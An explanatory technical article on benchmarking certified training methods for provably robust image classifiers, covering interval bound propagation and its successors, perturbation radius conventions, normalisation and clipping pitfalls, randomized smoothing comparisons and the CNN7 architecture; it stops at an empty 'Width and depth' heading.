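# Benchmarking and Fair Comparison of Certified Training Methods

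## What certified training is and what its results tables report

Certified training means training a neural network so that a computer can later prove, one input at a time, that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. Most of the work is on image classifiers. Researchers compare certified training methods in tables that list two or three percentages for each method, and a new method often leads the old ones by less than a percentage point.

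Those percentages depend not only on the training method but also on the size of the allowed change, the network, the length of training, the tuning effort and the program that searches for proofs. These other factors sometimes change the percentages by more than the gap between the methods being compared. Two re-evaluations, both published at the machine-learning conference ICML, have tried to isolate the method's effect. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) rebuilt the leading methods in one code library and tuned each systematically. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) ran an automatic search for each method's best compromises between accuracy on ordinary images and provable robustness.

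### Why proving robustness is expensive

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. On images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Proving anything about such changes requires specifying which ones are allowed. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a fixed radius ε, so all pixels can change at once.

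A classifier gives an image one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. A margin is the true class's logit minus another class's logit. The network is robust at an image if every margin is positive for every input in the ball around that image.

One bad image is enough to show that a network is not robust. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, searches for one by stepping repeatedly in the direction that raises the network's loss, pulling the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. A bad image may exist even when PGD finds none. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The worst image that PGD found at ε = 0.1, after 200 steps and 10 random restarts, was still classified as an eight, but exhaustive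 search found an image that the network classifies as a two.

A proof has to cover every image in the ball. The networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. If no neuron switches between these two states within the ball, the network is linear there and its worst case is easy to compute. Each neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases. The exact problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Complete verifiers solve the exact problem unless they reach a time limit first. Incomplete verifiers quickly compute rough bounds on the logits, but leave some robust images undecided.

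Adversarial training, which trains the network on the images that PGD finds, does not solve this problem. Mao and colleagues trained such a network with ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 88.67% of the test images correctly, and a strong set of attacks failed on 72.41%. Their verifier then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none. The network may well be robust on most of that 72%, but nobody can prove it. Certified training instead puts a fast incomplete verifier inside the training loop, so that training favours networks that are easy to verify.

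### Three accuracies and their order

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. Older papers often report errors instead, which are 100% minus the accuracy.

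For a given network, set of test images and radius, certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, and adversarial accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy. If a sound verifier (one that never proves anything false) certifies an image, the ball around that image contains no misclassified image, so no attack can find one, and the certified image also counts towards adversarial accuracy. Any image that counts towards adversarial accuracy also counts towards natural accuracy, because the ball includes the unperturbed original, which the network must therefore classify correctly.

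The true share of robust images lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. A perfect attack and a complete verifier with unlimited time would make the two equal. In practice there is a gap, which consists of images on which the attack failed and the verifier found no proof. Its size depends a lot on how the network was trained. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues trained at 2/255, the gap is 0.11 points with plain interval training (56.10% adversarial, 55.99% certified) and 3.28 points with a newer method called MTL-IBP (67.69% and 64.41%). A table that shows certified accuracy above adversarial accuracy contains a mistake or mixes figures from different networks or radii.

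### Interval bound propagation by hand

Most certified training is built on interval bound propagation (IBP), an incomplete verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W and biases b maps intervals with centres μ and half-widths r to intervals with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to the two ends of each interval separately. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

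Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the true class has the constant logit 3 and the only other class has the logit h₁ + h₂, so the margin is m = 3 − h₁ − h₂. The input is (0, 0), where the margin is 3, and the radius is 1.

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each hidden neuron lies in [0, 2]. Their sum lies in [0, 4], so the margin lies in [−1, 3]. The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input.

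Yet the network is robust there. If both neurons are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, and if only one is active, its value is at most 2, so the margin never falls below 1. The IBP bound is looser because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could equal 2 at once, although h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. For radius ε, the IBP bound on the margin is 3 − 4ε and the true minimum is 3 − 2ε. IBP therefore certifies this input for radii below 0.75, while the network is robust for radii below 1.5.

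To turn the bound into a training loss, IBP builds a set of worst-case logits: the true class gets its lowest possible value and every other class its highest. In the example these are 3 and 4. The usual cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is 0.049 at the unperturbed input and 1.313 on the worst-case logits. The true worst case, m = 1, has a loss of 0.313. Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the two computable losses,

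L = κ · (loss on the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits),

with κ starting at 1 and falling during training while the radius grows from zero.

Training on so crude a bound works because the weights adapt until the intervals are nearly tight. For one IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone showed that the worst-case error was no more than 68.44%, and an exact solver with a time limit lowered that bound only to 67.96%. But constraining the weights this way reduces natural accuracy. The IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for the much smaller radius of 2/255 has a natural accuracy of 67.49%, against 91.27% for the same architecture with standard training.

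### The methods built on IBP

One way to improve on IBP is to tighten the bound. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons and then works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. In the two-input example, a ReLU whose input z lies in [−2, 2] stays below the line (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so m ≥ 0. The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with separate intervals. Training uses the mixture (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP as the lower bound on the margin, and usually shifts the weight towards plain IBP as the radius grows.

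Mao and colleagues note that training with more precise relaxations, which give tighter bounds, often produces worse networks. Earlier work attributes this to loss surfaces that are less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Later methods kept the crude interval bounds but applied them to a smaller part of the problem.

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP only to a small box of radius λε, with λ below 1, around the point the attack found. Suppose the attack in the example ends at the corner (1, 1) and λ is 0.25. SABR shifts the small box inwards to keep it inside the ball, so both inputs lie in [0.5, 1]. Then h₁ is at most 2, h₂ is at most 0.5, and the lower bound on the margin is 0.5.

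TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP to propagate the input box through the first part, then uses PGD to search the resulting box for the values that give the highest loss after passing through the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from the smaller input box that SABR uses.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the geometry and adds up two losses:

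L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv

Here L_adv is the loss at the point that a PGD attack finds. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues searched for the weight α between 0.01 and 0.05 at radius 2/255, and between 0.4 and 0.6 at 8/255. So the method is close to adversarial training with a small IBP term at the smaller radius, and about half IBP at the larger one.

### Losses that bound the worst case and losses that approximate it

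IBP and CROWN-IBP give upper bounds: their loss on the perturbed input is never below the true worst-case loss. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP give estimates that can land on either side. On the two-input network at radius 1, with an attack that reaches the worst point, the values are:

| Loss | Margin used | Value | Always an upper bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.049 | no |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1 | 0.313 | no |
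| MTL-IBP, α = 0.02 | 1 and −1 | 0.333 | no |
| SABR, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.474 | no |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0 | 0.693 | yes |
| IBP | −1 | 1.313 | yes |

The MTL-IBP and SABR losses are both above the true worst-case loss of 0.313 in this example, but this is not guaranteed. If the attack had stopped at (0.5, 0), where the margin is 2, the MTL-IBP loss would have been 0.151, less than half the true value.

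An unsound training loss does not make the final certificate unsound, because the verifier computes the certificate from the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. Designers of training methods can therefore use any loss that produces good networks, and the approximate losses have generally produced better ones than the upper bounds.

Mao and colleagues estimated the share of neurons that can switch state inside the perturbation ball for their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. Sampling images gives a lower bound on this share, and IBP gives an upper bound. The bounds are 0.97% and 1.26% for the IBP-trained network, and 1.53% and 3.42% for the MTL-IBP network. Interval bounds are much looser for the MTL-IBP network, so its certified accuracy depends more on having a strong verifier and the time to run it.

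### Reading one row

The published result for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy. On the 10,000-image test set, this means that the network classifies 8,011 images correctly, and that for 6,324 of those a verifier has proved that the answer stays correct however the pixel values change, as long as none changes by more than 2/255 of its full range. The other 1,687 correctly classified images have no certificate. Some of them have adversarial perturbations, and others may be robust but too hard for the verifier. The two accuracies don't show how many images are in each group.

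The closest published results are from STAPS, with 79.76% standard accuracy and 62.98% certified accuracy, and SABR, with 79.24% and 62.84%. MTL-IBP certifies 26 more test images than STAPS.

A good many choices stand behind a row like this, and few of them appear in it:

- the norm and the radius, including the radius used in training, which can differ from the one used in testing
- the network, here CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than ten million parameters
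- the number of epochs, the pace at which the radius grows, and the learning rate
- the method's own settings, such as α (for this benchmark MTL-IBP also runs its attack over a larger radius than 2/255)
- the weight of the penalty against overfitting, and the handling of batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network
- the random seed (Mao and colleagues report that the literature results are the best of three)
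- the images used for tuning, which according to Kaulen and colleagues are commonly the test images themselves
- the verifier and its time limit per image

The goal of the tuning also belongs on the list. Kaulen and colleagues report that De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of natural and certified accuracy, whereas *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone. As expected, the *CTBENCH* run of MTL-IBP had lower natural accuracy (78.82%) and higher certified accuracy (64.41%). Which result is better depends on what the network is for.

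### Copied figures

Researchers proposing a new method need figures for existing methods, and producing them again takes a lot of computation. The *CTBENCH* tuning took up to 250 training runs for a benchmark. Verification takes further time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR networks. Researchers therefore commonly copy a competing method's figures from the paper that introduced it. Mao and colleagues object that they do this even when the verifier and its time budget differ.

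A copied figure can make the new method look better than it is. Gowal and colleagues announced that IBP had cut the verified error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1. The 3.67% was a literature result for a method by Wong and colleagues. The same results table has a second row for that method, which Gowal's team had retrained themselves, and there the error is 3.01%. Against the rerun the improvement shrinks from 1.44 points to 0.78. (Part of the difference between 3.67% and 3.01% may come from the verifier, since the team checked its own networks with an exact solver.)

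Comparing published results can also understate a method's gain. Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 66.94% for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against a literature result of 68.44% for IBP. They explain in a footnote that the IBP result required an additional PGD loss during training, and that IBP without it reaches 73.52%. The tighter bound appears to reduce the error by 1.5 points in the published figures, but the reduction is 6.58 points against IBP trained without the extra loss.

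## Perturbation radius, norm and pixel scale

Copying a result from another paper makes sense only if both papers tested the same set of perturbations, and the radius alone doesn't determine that set. A radius such as ε = 0.1 also needs a pixel scale and a norm, the rule that combines the individual pixel changes into one size. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most papers divide these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, and write the radius as a fraction (8/255) or a decimal (0.0314). Gowal and colleagues specify this scale in a footnote. On this scale, the MNIST radius of 0.1 equals 25.5/255, more than three times 8/255, the larger of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii.

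### Normalisation and the radius

Networks for colour images usually receive a further rescaled input. For each colour channel c, the program subtracts the channel's mean μ over the training set and divides by its standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ_c) / σ_c

Subtracting the mean moves the perturbation ball without resizing it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ_c changes the radius from ε to ε/σ_c. With σ_c = 0.2, a radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 becomes 0.157. Mao and colleagues normalise CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but not MNIST.

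If a program applies 0.0314 to normalised inputs without first dividing it by 0.2, it tests a radius of 0.0314 × 0.2, or 1.6/255, on the original pixel scale. The result would appear under 8/255 although the perturbations were five times smaller.

Using one normalized radius for all three channels is a subtler mistake. Suppose the stated radius is 8/255 and the channels' standard deviations are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25. If the program computes 0.157 from the first channel and applies it everywhere, it tests radii of 8/255, 8.8/255 and 10/255. This ball is too large, so the certificates hold but certified accuracy may come out too low. If it uses the third channel's value, 0.125, it tests about 6.4/255, 7/255 and 8/255. This ball leaves out images that the stated radius allows, so some certificates may be false.

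The remedy is to use a separate half-width for each channel, which adds no computation to IBP because it already tracks a half-width for every input. Another option is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. This layer is linear with weights 1/σ_c, so the IBP rule for linear layers automatically converts ε to ε/σ_c, and the user works only with radii on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Clipping to valid pixels

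A nearly black pixel cannot get darker by the full radius. At 8/255, a pixel with value 0.01 has the interval [−0.021, 0.041], but only [0, 0.041] contains valid pixel values. The effect is largest on MNIST, where most background pixels are exactly 0. At ε = 0.3, clipping to valid values halves the interval of each of these pixels.

A verifier that does not clip perturbed images to the valid pixel range has to prove robustness for invalid images too, so its certificates hold but it may find fewer of them. An attack that does not clip can return images with invalid pixel values, which makes adversarial accuracy too low. If the verifier clips and the attack doesn't, certified accuracy can exceed adversarial accuracy even when every proof is correct.

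Clipping to the wrong range is worse, because the certified set may not contain the original image. For example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, valid normalised pixels run from −2.5 to 2.5. A program that clips them to [0, 1] keeps only original values between 0.5 and 0.7.

The formulas in the papers rarely show whether the perturbation ball is clipped to the valid pixel range. Gowal and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all define the ball as every point within ε of the image, without restricting it to valid pixel values, so a reader has to check the code.

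### Where 2/255, 8/255 and 1/255 come from

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reported CIFAR-10 results at both 2/255 and 8/255. They describe 8/255 as the radius typically considered in empirical work, meaning work on attacks and defences without proofs. At that radius their best single network had a verified error of 78.22%, only about 12 percentage points below the 90% error of a classifier that puts every image in the same class. At 2/255 the verified error was 46.11%, compared with an earlier verified result of 80% by Dvijotham and colleagues. Of the two radii, 2/255 was the only one at which provable training already produced reasonably useful networks.

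Gowal and colleagues used the same two radii later that year. They also trained on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, where they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and chose a radius of 1/255. The verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a constant classifier, and they stressed that nobody else had formally shown any robustness on ImageNet, even at such a small radius. Mao and colleagues list TinyImageNet results from the literature, the earliest from 2020, and these all use 1/255 too.

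These radii are more conventions than estimates of what an attacker can do. Wong and colleagues call it a major challenge to work out which perturbations a network should resist.

Two of the early comparisons involved mismatched radii. Mirman and colleagues had also trained networks with interval bounds in 2018, but they had normalised their images differently, so their ε was not equivalent to that of Gowal and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues therefore reported those results in an appendix instead of their main table. They did include a result by Dvijotham and colleagues at ε = 0.03 (7.65/255) in the main table's rows for 8/255, and noted the difference in a footnote. That result had a verified error of 73.33%, compared with 67.96% for IBP.

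For a given network, the true share of robust images cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. The mismatch therefore favored Dvijotham and colleagues, who used the smaller radius, and IBP still leads by 5.37 points.

Its size can only be estimated roughly. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the verified error of the IBP networks rose by about 3 points for each 1/255. In *CTBENCH*, the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP falls by about 4.8 points for each 1/255. At these rates, a mismatch of 0.35/255 would change the result by one or two points, although each radius has its own network and the decline may not be even. A difference of that size did not matter much in 2018, but it would matter a lot now, when 0.26 points separate the published results of MTL-IBP and STAPS at 2/255.

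### The ℓ2 radius of 36/255

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

The standard ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 comes from an appendix to the same paper by Wong and colleagues. They wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ ball they had already used, and converted the radius with

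ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞

where d is the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ε∞ = 0.1 gives ε₂ = 1.58, which is the value they report. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 inputs, and for ε∞ = 2/255 the formula gives 62.5/255. They report 36/255. That is the result for d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a single channel, so the standard radius appears to rest on a count that leaves out two of the three colours.

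This does not undermine comparisons among ℓ2 methods that all use 36/255. But an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is not the volume equivalent of an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and results at the two radii should not be treated as tests of equal difficulty.

### Converting a certificate from one norm to the other

Even a correct volume match would not carry a proof across, because neither ball would contain the other. A valid conversion needs containment. If all d inputs change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is √d · ε, and for CIFAR-10 √d is about 55.4. This gives two rules:

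- An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For 36/255 that is only about 0.65/255.
- An ℓ2 certificate has to reach √d · ε to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. For 2/255 that is about 0.43, or 111/255, and for 8/255 it is 1.74.

In the opposite direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation can fall entirely on one input coordinate.

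Lipschitz-bounded networks show why this matters. Their layers limit how far the output can move when the input moves. In a 1-Lipschitz network the output never moves further than the input, measured in ℓ2. Such a network is robust at radius ε wherever its margin exceeds √2 · ε, so a margin of 0.2 is just enough for 36/255. (If the network takes normalised inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2, every perturbation arrives five times larger and the margin has to exceed 1.)

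*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre et al., 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 for its largest network, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. *CTBENCH* reports 64.41% for MTL-IBP, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The agreement is a coincidence, since the two results use different norms and radii.

Meunier and colleagues also tested at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees 1.95/255 in ℓ∞ and so allows a fairer comparison. At that radius, the same network certifies 33.0% of images, and the best competing Lipschitz network they list certifies 36.0%. MTL-IBP is far ahead for ℓ∞ guarantees near 2/255, but its ℓ∞ certificates are no use for ℓ2 guarantees at 36/255. Either network may well be more robust in the other norm than the conversion can prove.

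Mao and colleagues limit *CTBENCH* to ℓ∞, arguing that no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. They argue this well for bound propagation, since a box enclosing an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 would have to cover every valid image. But the claim is too strong in general, because Lipschitz networks have deterministic ℓ2 certificates on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100.

### Randomized smoothing in an ℓ∞ table

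Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a network on all of them and returns the most frequent class. If that class has a probability of at least p₊ under the noise, and every other class at most p₋, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.9/255, which is large enough to certify at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

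*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method intended to reduce the penalty from this conversion. The first step uses a noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that fades out the parts that matter less for the task. The second step works on the masked image and needs less noise for the same ℓ∞ guarantee. The paper cites earlier proofs that the √d penalty is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

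Mao and colleagues set these results beside their own for CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Natural accuracy | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP, trained for 2/255 | 67.49 | 55.99 | – |
| SABR, trained for 2/255 | 77.86 | 63.61 | – |
| MTL-IBP, trained for 2/255 | 78.82 | 64.41 | – |
| IBP, trained for 8/255 | 48.51 | – | 35.28 |
| SABR, trained for 8/255 | 52.71 | – | 35.34 |
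| MTL-IBP, trained for 8/255 | 54.28 | – | 35.41 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.12 | 79.21 | 48.79 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 73.61 | 48.79 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.50 | 65.47 | 51.98 | 8.96 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.75 | 57.71 | 44.64 | 11.91 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 1.00 | 49.96 | 40.71 | 14.07 |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 1.50 | 39.86 | 31.41 | 14.57 |

The best smoothing result at 2/255 is 51.98%, 12.43 points below MTL-IBP. At 8/255 the gap is 20.84 points. Some of the difference at 2/255 comes from comparing networks with different natural accuracies. Plain IBP leads smoothing with σ = 0.50, which has a similar natural accuracy, by only 4.01 points. But at a natural accuracy of about 79%, MTL-IBP leads smoothing by 15.62 points.

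The zeros follow from the conversion, because covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the formula requires the other classes to have a combined probability below about two in a trillion, and no practical number of noisy copies can establish that. With σ = 0.50, the limit is about 1 in 4,000, which is feasible to establish, but this much noise lowers natural accuracy.

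The table supports the conclusion that deterministic training gives better ℓ∞ certificates than smoothing on CIFAR-10. It can't show which is better in ℓ2, where smoothing certificates need no norm conversion.

The exact gaps are uncertain for two reasons. The first two smoothing rows have the same certified accuracy of 48.79% even though their natural accuracies differ by 5.6 points, so one of the values may have been copied by mistake. Lyu and colleagues also designed a deliberately challenging benchmark based on CIFAR-10, but the table is labeled only CIFAR-10. If the table's figures come from that benchmark, the two families were not classifying the same images.

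### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

An IBP certificate holds with certainty, apart from programming and rounding errors, whereas a smoothing certificate holds only with a chosen confidence because it relies on an estimate of p₊ from a finite sample. If that confidence is 99.9% per image, the expected number of failed estimates on 10,000 test images is at most ten, or 0.1 points of certified accuracy. This is negligible compared with the 12-point gap in the table, but not compared with the gaps between some of the deterministic methods.

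The practical differences probably matter more. A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network. Meunier and colleagues also point out that a single prediction often takes hundreds of runs of that network.

A method's family does not always determine which kind of guarantee it gives. Wong and colleagues use random projections to estimate their bounds quickly during training. At test time they can compute the bounds exactly, but for networks where that takes too much computation, they derive a version that holds with high probability. In their MNIST example, a certificate depends on 6,572 separate estimates, and each must be enlarged by about 28% to keep the total chance of failure below 1%.

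The Lipschitz certificates of Meunier and colleagues are deterministic in principle, but they rely on an iterative estimate of each layer's largest stretching factor. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early would make the certified radius too large. Meunier and colleagues therefore run 100 iterations per layer before certifying, compared with one per step during training.

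### Training at a larger radius than the test

The radius in a results table is the one the verifier used. Training often uses a larger radius. Gowal and colleagues found that this produces networks that generalise better, presumably because a network that is only just robust on its training images will fail on many new ones. The certificates remain valid because verification still uses the reported radius.

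The best ratio of training radius to test radius depends on the method. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and reported whichever network had the lowest verified error at each test radius. For IBP, that was the network trained at 0.2 when the test radius was 0.1, and the network trained at 0.4 at every other test radius. For the method of Wong and colleagues, the best training radius always equaled the test radius. Using the same ratio for both methods would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

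On MNIST at a test radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues trained every method at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tried training at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius; SABR and STAPS did best at 1.5 and the other methods at 1. At the larger test radii, and on TinyImageNet, they trained at the test radius.

"Training radius" can also refer to different things. For SABR at 2/255, the attack searches a ball of radius 3/255, but the small box that IBP then propagates has a radius of 0.3/255. MTL-IBP computes its interval bounds at 2/255 and runs its attack at 4/255. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tune the training radius and the attack radius separately.

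A paper should disclose all of these values. If a new method trains at 1.5 times the test radius and its baseline does not, some of the gain may come from the larger radius, which the baseline could also use. Missing or inconsistent values also make results hard to reproduce. Gowal and colleagues state in their main text that the CIFAR-10 training radius equals the test radius, but their appendix puts it 10% higher, so anyone repeating the 8/255 experiment has to choose between training at 8/255 and at 8.8/255.

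## Standard datasets and network architectures

Papers on certified training have settled on five combinations of dataset and perturbation radius, and on one network, CNN7. This makes results easy to compare, but a ranking of methods on CNN7 may not hold on another network, and on some of the five combinations the newest methods' results now differ little from those of plain IBP.

### From MNIST to TinyImageNet

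| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Usual radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 |
| Downscaled ImageNet (rare) | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 1/255 |

MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 tests whether a method can certify an easy task without losing much accuracy. At 0.3 the perturbations are large, but most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can remove much of the change by rounding each pixel to one or the other. This does not work on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where radii of 2/255 and 8/255 test how much natural accuracy a method keeps under a modest and a demanding guarantee.

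TinyImageNet has four times as many pixels per image as CIFAR-10 and 20 times as many classes, with 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. The perturbation radius used with it is also smaller, so we can't tell from results on the two datasets which of these differences makes a method perform better or worse. Early papers, including Gowal and colleagues' paper, also used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but neither of the two re-evaluations includes it.

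The standard datasets stop at TinyImageNet mainly because of low accuracy and long training times. Even with standard training, CNN7 classifies only 47.96% of TinyImageNet images correctly. The hyperparameter search by Kaulen and colleagues took 1,577 hours for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, compared with 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Verification is less of an obstacle, averaging 37 seconds per image on TinyImageNet and 47 on CIFAR-10.

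Extra classes can also increase computation. The original CROWN-IBP computes bounds for each class separately, so Mao and colleagues used a later version that bounds the loss directly. Both re-evaluations leave out downscaled ImageNet, where IBP had certified only a small share of images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and CNN7.

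### CNN7 layer by layer

CNN7 has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two linear layers, which connect every input to every output. A stride of 2 means that the filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width. For CIFAR-10 the layers are:

| Layer | Type | Stride | Output | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 1,728 |
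| 2 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 36,864 |
| 3 | 128 filters, 3 × 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 73,728 |
| 4 | 128 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 147,456 |
| 5 | 128 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 147,456 |
| 6 | linear | – | 512 | 16,777,216 |
| 7 | linear | – | 10 | 5,120 |

Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow every layer except the last. The network has about 17.2 million weights, almost 98% of them in layer 6. It also has about 230,000 ReLU neurons. Even if only 1% can switch state inside the perturbation ball, a complete verifier has about 2,300 undecided neurons to handle.

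On TinyImageNet, researchers double the stride of the last convolution to save computation. This keeps its output at 16 × 16 × 128, so layer 6 stays the same size instead of growing to 67 million weights. "CNN7" therefore refers to slightly different networks on different datasets.

CNN7's five convolutional layers date from 2018, when Gowal and colleagues used them in the largest of three networks, which they called small, medium and large. (Their small and medium networks are the ones that Wong and colleagues had called small and large, so the same name can mean different networks in different papers.) Zhang and colleagues used the design for CROWN-IBP. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues took a seven-layer network from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues and added batch normalisation to every layer but the last. Later papers use this version.

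### One network for every method

Comparing methods on the same network removes an obvious source of unfairness. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues could not scale one of the competing methods beyond their medium network, while IBP could use the large one. Part of IBP's lead over that method could therefore have come from the larger network.

The evidence at the time also made CNN7 a reasonable choice. Shi and colleagues compared it with Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, which both have shortcut connections around groups of layers. Using their improved version of IBP and 160 training epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they certified 34.42% of test images with CNN7, 34.09% with Wide-ResNet and 33.09% with ResNeXt. Mao and colleagues cite this work to claim that CNN7 does uniformly better across settings, which is a little too strong. Wide-ResNet was ahead by 0.1 points with 70 epochs, and on TinyImageNet Shi and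 colleagues used a Wide-ResNet five times smaller than Xu's to save training time.

The network can also change which method performs better. In one of the TinyImageNet schedules that Shi and colleagues tried, ordinary IBP's certified accuracy was 0.51 percentage points higher than CROWN-IBP's on CNN7 and 0.67 points lower on ResNeXt. They report no repeated runs for that dataset, so chance may explain some of these differences.

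A larger reversal appears in an earlier paper on which Mao was also the first author. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compared SABR with IBP-R, a method that adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the results were:

| Network | IBP-R, certified | SABR, certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-layer network used by IBP-R's developers | 62.0% | 57.7% |
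| CNN7 | 60.87% | 62.84% |

IBP-R leads by 4.3 points on its own network (62.0% to 57.7%) and trails by about 2 on CNN7. This difference can't all be attributed to architecture, because the 62.0% is a literature result that IBP-R's developers had tuned for, and the 57.7% comes from a rerun by others.

IBP-R also certified fewer images on the larger CNN7 than its developers reported on their smaller network, which suggests its settings did not carry over well.

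A common network can therefore favour the methods that researchers developed on it, including SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP. A common training schedule can also favour the method it was designed for. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) proposed an alternative to IBP and tested it with IBP's schedule, stressing that this schedule had been designed around IBP.

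### Width and depth

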